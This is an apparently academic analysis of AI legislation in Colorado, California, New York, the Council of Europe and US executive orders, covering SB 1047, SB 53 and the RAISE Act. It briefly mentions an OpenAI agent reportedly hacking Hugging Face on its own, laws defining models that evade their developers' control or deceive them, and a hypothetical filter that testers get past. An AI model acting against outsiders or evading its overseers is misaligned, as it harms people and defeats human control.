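The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the 2024 law it replaces "never implemented", which is true in practice. But the final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* postpones almost everything in it to 1 January, apparently including the repeal of the 2024 law. Read literally, it leaves that law in force from 30 June until the end of 2026. In August the Colorado Department of Law (2026) still cited a power "as enacted by SB24-205", which fits this reading. Companies had little reason to care, because Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer.

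January may not change much either, because the agreement in the xAI case delays enforcement. xAI has 28 days after the state makes its rules to file a motion, and Weiser can't enforce the new law until the court rules on it. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law. Far less of the law is open to the equal-protection argument now that the duty to prevent disparities is gone, but a free-speech claim could still target the notices.

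Weiser must adopt rules on the explanations, corrections and human reviews by 1 January. Businesses and rights groups disagreed about the rules at a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. The legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

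In the same session, Colorado passed a law requiring chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for users at risk of suicide. As with the EU's nudifier ban, legislators were more willing to act on a harm with recognisable victims than on biased hiring.

### Why a broad law met more resistance than a narrow one

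Jacobson and colleagues studied why some AI bills divide American legislators by party and others don't. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. Seventy-three percent of respondents, including 70 percent of Republicans, saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern, and 65 percent wanted to start regulating it at once. The parties differed more over how to regulate it. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only about 2 percent of those contacted responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

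The study also followed four laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and it identifies four triggers of partisan conflict:

1. **The definition of the problem.** An Idaho bill of 2019 covered software that assesses defendants before trial, and at first it required the tools to be free of bias. Some legislators disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor shifted to transparency, the bias requirement disappeared, and the bill passed unanimously.
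2. **The policy tool.** In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later a small group of Republicans opposed making some employers report applicants' race, even though the measure had no enforcement provisions.
3. **The people who take part.** Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to on AI, so a united business lobby can turn a bill into a party fight.
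4. **The policy subsystem.** A bill about policing or insurance can inherit the old quarrels of that field.

Sponsors have some control over the last of these because AI affects so many fields. They can place an issue in whichever policy field is most favourable, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Political scientists already used "venue shopping" for choosing a friendly institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. Subsystem shopping concerns what the issue is taken to be about.

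Two earlier Colorado laws show the difference framing can make. A 2021 law made insurers test their algorithms for unfair discrimination. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. Jacobson and colleagues credit the sponsors' decision to combine schools with policing, which separated the bill from the usual argument about crime.

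A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the facial-recognition law restricted public bodies, so no large group of private firms had to change how it did business. Two laws are too few to separate that effect from the effect of clever placement. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, which leaves out the cases where placement failed.

The cases studied by Jacobson and colleagues end in 2022, but the 2024 law had all four triggers. It defined the problem as discrimination, imposed a legal duty instead of a notice, and gave employers, banks, insurers, landlords and software companies a common reason to oppose it. It also covered half a dozen policy fields. The 2026 law relies on notice, correction and review, the kind of tools both parties had accepted before. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats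 accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to avoid a stronger one.

How easily a law passes does not determine how long it lasts. The insurance law passed against united Republican opposition and is still in force. The 2026 law treats insurers subject to the insurance law as complying with the 2026 law in their insurance business. The insurance law covers one industry, which already had a regulator with expertise in pricing.

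Colorado's record fits poorly with the advocacy coalition framework, which expects a law's policy core to survive while the coalition behind it stays in power. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers from 2024 to 2026, yet the 2024 law lost its policy core, the duty to prevent discrimination. The framework makes an exception for changes imposed by a higher jurisdiction, and federal pressure might qualify, but no court had ruled when the legislature voted. A better explanation is that the party in power was never the same as the coalition behind the law, since the governor doubted the law's core principle on the day he signed it.

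The lack of a product-safety bargain probably also mattered. The AI Act imposes duties on companies but gives them one set of rules for 27 countries in return. Colorado offered companies no larger market, and its legislature could undo the law in two weeks.

### A treaty that leaves companies to governments

The Council of Europe, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, approached AI as a human rights issue. Its Parliamentary Assembly called for a binding instrument on AI in 2020, and a committee set up in 2022 negotiated one. The talks included the EU and eleven non-member states, among them the United States, Canada and Japan (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025, *Regulating AI from Europe*). Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Critics complained that governments shut NGOs out of the real drafting, allegedly because the United States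 would not share certain information with them. The Council replied that states had discussed drafts privately before publishing them, as its rules allow.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law places duties on states. They must make sure that activities involving AI respect principles such as human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, and equality. They must also provide remedies for human rights violations, have risks assessed and managed, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The Convention does not cover national defence, and it allows states to exempt activities that protect national security.

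The Convention's rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from the rest of the private sector, but it can do this either by applying the Convention's rules to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". So a country must make a city council follow the Convention's principles when the council uses the hiring program, but it could decide that its existing employment law is enough when the retail chain uses it.

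The first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. Signing shows an intention to join, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The United States signed under President Biden. The next administration went to court against Colorado's rule on unintended disparities, so it is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve a treaty on equality in AI. The EU plans to carry out the Convention mainly through the AI Act, so in member states protection against biased hiring software still depends on the Act's postponed duties.

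### Can ordinary courts do the work instead?

| Durability test | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding text | Yes, until its repeal | Yes | Only for parties that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Named duty-holder | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | States; companies only through national law |
| Regulator with powers | Attorney general | Attorney general, at present held back by the xAI agreement | Each state chooses its own oversight body |
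| Duties in application | At most on paper | From 1 January 2027 | Depends on ratification |
| Survived an attempt to weaken it | No | Too early to tell | No serious attempt so far |

Rights advocates can object that these tests count only AI-specific laws, although courts have enforced rights against computer programs without such laws. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law authorising it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Jacobson and colleagues mention that a lawsuit in Idaho over algorithms in Medicaid decisions helped persuade sceptical legislators to regulate other software.

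Colorado's 2026 law supports this objection. It preserves every existing right and remedy under discrimination law, and does not excuse violations because an automated system was used. It confirms that applicants can bring discrimination claims against the software company as well as the employer, and voids contracts that shift either firm's liability for its own discrimination to the other. On this view, Colorado removed a duty that nobody had enforced and left the older, tested law in place.

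The weak point is evidence, as in the EU, because a rejected woman won't learn from the notices that the program shortlists men more often. The 2024 law's impact assessments would have given companies a reason to look for that gap and the attorney general a record to request. Without them, the woman has to sue on suspicion and hope a court orders the company to hand over its data.

Existing discrimination law may also be less secure than the objection assumes. The Justice Department attacked the principle of requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities. If a court accepted that argument, companies could try to use it against older laws that can treat such disparities as discrimination.

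## California and New York: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Three months after Colorado's governor signed a law against algorithmic discrimination, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener. It addressed a larger and less certain danger, aiming to stop the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which makes companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and by March 2026 the state's governor and legislators had replaced most of its text with SB 53's.

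### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing power cost over $100 million. That compute threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill also covered some expensive modified versions of those models. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year.

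Developers had to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on the same scale from a model that committed what would be a serious crime while acting with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity. A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

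1. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
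3. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
4. Every year an independent auditor had to check compliance, and a senior executive had to sign a statement to the attorney general.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping a model's training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled. This excluded copies that other people had downloaded, so a company that released its model openly would not have needed to build in a remote kill switch. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who could train a model covered by the bill, and be able to cut them off.

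The legal standard was reasonable care, as in Colorado's 2024 law. The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

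Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already owe reasonable care under negligence law. But a victim sues for negligence after the harm. SB 1047's main addition would have been to let the state act before any harm occurred, against a company that refused to test a model.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk and let the attorney general ask a court to have a model deleted. Wiener dropped both provisions, along with criminal penalties for perjury and a proposed regulatory division.

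### The coalitions

More than 150 people and organisations opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, trade associations, venture capital firms, members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Elon Musk gave it lukewarm support. Anthropic viewed the bill more favourably after it was amended, and told Newsom that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

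Opponents mainly argued that government should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. They said that developers who might be held responsible for anything a general-purpose model could do would build less or build elsewhere, and that California and the United States would lose their lead. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build a product on an open model that its maker might have to switch off, and that universities would suffer most. OpenAI added that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for the federal government.

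Critics also complained that the risks were speculative. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, derided the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes a more careful version of the argument, made by Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress. She thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements, and wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable problems such as discrimination, misinformation, fake intimate images and lost jobs.

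Lofgren used the rights framing against the catastrophic-risk one. Wiener replied that other bills covered the problems she had named. One of those bills, against discrimination by AI, died in the same session when its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after the Senate cut it back drastically. The defeat of SB 1047, which dealt with hypothetical harms, therefore did not help this bill on existing harms.

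Supporters argued that AI was developing so quickly that a legislature that waited for proof of harm would act only after a disaster. Anthropic wrote that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Supporters also noted that most of the big developers had already promised the White House, and then a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models, and argued that the bill only made those promises binding. Bengio called it "a bare minimum" because it let companies choose their own tests.

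The charge of speculation was a fair description of the evidence in 2024, when no AI model had caused a catastrophe. It was a weaker objection to SB 1047 itself, because the bill would have applied mainly to models that did not exist yet and required developers to find out what those models could do. Since an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a model acting on its own against outsiders is no longer hypothetical, though mass casualties are still a forecast.

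The legislature passed the bill despite the opponents' numbers. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, conceded much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California had a role and could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he objected to how the bill selected models and to the evidence behind it.

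He first complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where the system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data.

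These two complaints are in tension, since a law that covered small models would burden many more companies. The second also depends on asking what a system is for, as the EU's high-risk rules do with hiring software. That test suits hiring software better than a model that can explain how to produce a virus, because the model has that ability whether the company sells it as a recipe assistant or a laboratory tool.

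Newsom's third objection was that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough. That is hard to decide for catastrophic risks. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may turn out to be useless and late ones may come after the harm.

The message also emphasizes that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The head of the Chamber of Progress had predicted a veto because Newsom regarded the technology industry as a crown jewel of the state's economy.

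The law Newsom signed a year later, SB 53, suggests that he objected mainly to the weight of SB 1047's duties, not to its selection of models by size. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If selecting models by size had been the real obstacle, he should have found SB 53 just as hard to sign. Newsom could answer that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, and that SB 53 has a state department review the definitions every year, but he would then be conceding that the weight of the duties mattered most.

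In a California State Senate press release, one of SB 1047's sponsors called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. He also thought the bill had started a national movement.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, was now helping to design what came next. The group published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, quotes the report at length.

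The working group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond older technologies such as search engines. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, and concluded that developers should have to disclose what they know about their models' risks. It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also supported independent evaluation and suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct, even if that conduct is legal. It warned against relying on a single number to set thresholds, and against selecting companies by size, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model.

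Much of this was already in SB 1047. The vetoed bill excluded harm from information people could easily find elsewhere, which is a version of marginal risk. It also would have required developers to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and submit to audits, and it would have protected whistleblowers. The report mainly gave these ideas the backing of a group the governor had chosen himself.

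Wiener based SB 53 on the report, then cut the bill back in response to opponents. According to the committee, the changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if someone was harmed.

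The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

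A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then comply with it. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models inside the company. SB 1047 had no equivalent to these regular reports on internal use, which matter because a company may run its most capable model privately for months before anyone outside sees it.

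Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company adds a filter, but testers get past it in one attempt out of ten. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 instead holds the company to its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model whose filter fails that often, the release is a violation. If it only requires the company to review the results before deciding, the company can review them and release the model.

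The company can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. SB 53 therefore allows a company to abandon a promise only if it discloses the change.

### New York adopts most of California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger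 safeguards.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the December version, which had not taken effect, and copies the definitions and most of the duties in California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final text omits the audits and whistleblower protection found in earlier drafts.

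New York kept some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, which is almost exactly the rule in SB 1047. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers will fund the office and must tell it who owns them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
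|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Any developer; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it; file an ownership statement |
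| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | None, but companies must describe their use of outside assessors | As in SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | None |
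| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, for harm or an imminent threat; damages as well | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; new office makes rules and receives reports |

### What the coalition gave up

The outcome so far fits the advocacy coalition framework's prediction that coalitions give up secondary beliefs first. Audits, shutdown capability, penalties and reporting deadlines seem secondary, because each is one means of making developers careful. The coalition lost audits and shutdown capability entirely, along with most of the penalties. In return, catastrophic risk became a legal category in two large states, with named companies responsible for managing it.

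It does worse on liability. SB 1047's central principle was that a company training a frontier model owes the public a duty to prevent catastrophe, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes that duty. Both say in their opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but findings impose no obligations. If the duty of care was part of the coalition's policy core, the coalition gave up some of that core to get a law.

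The framework's defenders could reply that the prediction is about what people believe, and that Wiener and his allies never said they had been wrong about the duty. That is true, but it shows that the prediction is hard to test against legislation, because anyone can defend it by reclassifying a lost provision as secondary rather than core after the event. The more natural reading is that the coalition kept its definition of the problem and gave up its preferred remedy.

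Giving up the remedy widened the alliance behind the bill. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists 56 registered supporters, although Encode appears under three names. Five organisations opposed the bill, and four more opposed it unless it was changed. The supporters included unions, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and groups campaigning for children, alongside AI-safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Rights groups and AI-safety groups had mostly asked for different things in Brussels, but in Sacramento many of them could agree on disclosure, which is useful to both a privacy campaigner and someone worried about extinction. Ingold and colleagues found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where organisations with different core beliefs supported the same policy instrument.

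Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear by name on the list of opponents, though trade associations continued to oppose the bill. Such lists record who registered a position but not how hard anyone lobbied, and the committee warned that some entries might predate the latest amendments.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Legislators had been willing to pass the stronger bill, and the governor was the person the coalition had to satisfy. The same was true in New York, and to a large extent in Colorado. In all three states, the Democratic governor had more doubts about regulating AI than the Democratic legislature did.

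### Learning or a cheap law?

One explanation for SB 53 is that the two sides learned from each other. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn from each other in forums with professional norms, and Newsom's working group was such a forum. A prominent critic of SB 1047 helped lead the group, its report treated catastrophic risk as a serious subject, and SB 53 followed many of the report's recommendations. Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, fully supported SB 53. It said that it had considered the lessons of the earlier bill, and it preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024.

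Even the opposition sounded different in 2025, but its letter on SB 53 is weak evidence that anybody had changed their mind. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote of "very real risks" from small but malicious models to argue that the bill should cover models according to risk instead of the developer's size. They described this as their position on SB 1047 too.

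The other explanation is that industry accepted, or at least tolerated, a law that cost it little. Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The legislature said much the same in its findings. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU can fine the larger company up to $300 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

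The explanations are easiest to tell apart where the experts and the industry wanted different things, as they did on audits. The working group emphasised independent evaluation, and Kohler and Klaus had urged legislators to keep independent assessment as part of an approach they called "trust but verify". The bill's authors nevertheless removed the audit requirement to meet the opposition's concerns. If learning had driven the bill, audits should have been among the last provisions they cut. Without audits, verification depends largely on employees willing to report their employer.

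The industry associations failed, however, to remove the special whistleblower rules, the quarterly reports on internal use, or a penalty that could apply to paperwork errors. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations, but the law gives companies no such period. The working group's report had supported whistleblower protection and stressed the need for oversight of internal testing, so its arguments probably helped keep the first two provisions in the law.

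The evidence fits a bargain better than it fits learning. The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a law on a subject he had already conceded was serious, and industry's objections determined how much that law could require. SB 53 still has some value, because competition may tempt companies to drop their voluntary promises. One reason Anthropic gave for supporting the bill was that, without it, a company that kept its commitments would be at a disadvantage against one that abandoned them.

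Newsom presented SB 53 as good for business. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) described the law as a way to build public trust while innovation continued. Its headline promoted the law by appealing to competitiveness, which had been a reason to reject regulation of catastrophic risk in 2024.

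### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and reports on its new models, but checking whether the company follows the framework is much harder. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

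SB 53's narrower definition of an incident may keep those summaries short. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever certain failures, such as a breakdown in the controls on a model, demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 usually requires a report only when there has been an injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A hack like the one in July 2026 would have fitted SB 1047's definition more easily.

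On paper, SB 53 passes four of the five durability tests: it is binding, it specifies which companies must act, it already applies, and it has an enforcer. Enforcement powers are modest. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but the Office of Emergency Services mostly receives and reviews reports, and cannot order a company to change a model or stop using it. The main threat on the fifth test is federal law, to which SB 53 expressly gives way.

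The RAISE Act's supporters lost most of the text that the New York legislature passed, but the replacement gives officials more room to act than California's law does. Once the duties begin on 1 January 2027, the new office can write rules and may consider requiring further information from developers, including what happened after a critical incident. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to vote on them.

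## US executive action: rights and safety in one order, and what outlived it

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold later used in California's and New York's frontier laws. It also directed federal agencies to act against discrimination by hiring software and tenant-screening programs.

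An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can use powers Congress has granted but can't create new ones, and the next president can revoke it without a vote. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Mondaq notes. Some of its contents, mostly from the half about dangerous models, later returned in other forms.

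### The Blueprint and its commenters

The order's civil-rights provisions built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint stated the fundamental-rights framing clearly but was not legally binding. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

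While preparing it, the office asked the public about biometric technologies, which identify people from their bodies or infer their moods and intentions. *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) used the advocacy coalition framework to study the 130 replies. Nonprofit groups sent 44 of them, academics 29, companies 27, trade associations 13, private citizens 13 and government bodies four. Almost two-thirds of the replies mentioned facial recognition, far more than any other technology.

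Stewart and colleagues call the subsystem nascent, and the comments support that description. Just one comment was joint, submitted by three organisations. This is only a rough sign that coalitions had yet to form, because groups can coordinate without signing the same letter. About a fifth of the nonprofits and trade associations were less than ten years old. Stewart and colleagues also used software to score the language of the comments. Private citizens wrote less analytically than everyone else, and trade associations sounded slightly more positive, though the second difference could well be due to chance.

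The paper traces the 2023 order back through the Blueprint to these comments. That is plausible for the order's civil rights provisions, but the comments can't explain its rules on powerful models, because the office had asked about biometrics and the comment period closed ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Duties for agencies, reports from companies

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave most of its civil-rights work to federal agencies. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of existing discrimination law, and the Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, had to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order took several of these practices from the Blueprint, including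 notice, steps to reduce discrimination, and human review of adverse decisions. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators to act.

For powerful models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished model and how it performed in adversarial tests. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, they had to include any results on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's definition of these models gave three examples of dangerous abilities, including evading human control through deception.

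The order's rights and safety provisions therefore had different legal force. A company selling a biased hiring program had no new obligations to the government, although a retail chain with federal contracts could expect guidance. A frontier developer had to report to the government regularly, but the reporting rules gave the Commerce Department no power to stop it from training or releasing a model, even if its reports were alarming.

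Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025), who also apply the advocacy coalition framework, offer an explanation for such limits. They find two coalitions in US AI policy under Biden. "Innovation regulationists" held libertarian views and wanted minimal regulation, while "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. They conclude that the first group succeeded in keeping regulation limited. This fits the absence of a federal AI statute and helps explain why supporters of stricter rules had to rely on an order that one election could undo. Two coalitions may be too few to explain the order's contents, though. The order gave rights advocates and people worried about bioweapons separate instruments, based on separate laws, and the two instruments had different outcomes.

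### What remained of the rights half

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order making it US policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Competitiveness was now the official framing, but the administration kept much of the system for governing agencies' own use of AI.

In April 2025 the budget director issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which replaced the Biden administration's memo to agencies. The new memo kept the chief AI officers, the agencies' governance boards and the inventories of AI uses, as Brookings points out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. But the White House (2025) gave the officers a new job description, calling them "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet.

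*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memos. Biden's had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, and Trump's merged them into "high-impact AI". Suppose a federal agency uses the hiring program to rank its own applicants. Under the Biden memo, it had to look for discrimination and reduce it, tell applicants about the program, and offer an opt-out. Under the Trump memo, it must still test the program beforehand, record possible effects on civil rights, have someone outside the development team review it, and offer rejected applicants an appeal. An official must also sign to accept the risk. The agency therefore has to record that the program might disadvantage women, but the memo does not explicitly require it to fix the problem.

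Agencies can also exempt small pilot projects from the full requirements, or waive a requirement that would be an "unacceptable impediment" to their work. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* observes that algorithmic bias is missing from the new policy. Friedler (2026) is more favourable, treating both memos as civil-rights protections that grew out of years of work by researchers and campaigners.

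Both assessments are partly true, because the procedures survived better than their purpose. No company had to pay for the procedures, and some had a firmer basis than either memo, since Congress had required the inventories by law. Their practical value is uncertain under any president. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under the main federal AI authorities.

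A different order, issued in April 2025, mattered more for private employers. In it, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", the unintended disparities that Colorado's 2024 law also covered. Bias that a program learns from old hiring records is usually of this kind. The Labor Department's guidance on AI and hiring discrimination has also disappeared from government websites, according to Langevin. An order can't repeal the Civil Rights Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue over an unintended disparity in hiring. But a federal agency is much less likely to investigate on her behalf.

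The word "bias" stayed in federal policy, but its meaning changed. In July 2025 Trump barred agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### From safety to security

The Commerce Department had set up a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden's order, to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks. The institute outlived the order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden dangers in foreign models. Developers would still work with it by voluntary agreement.

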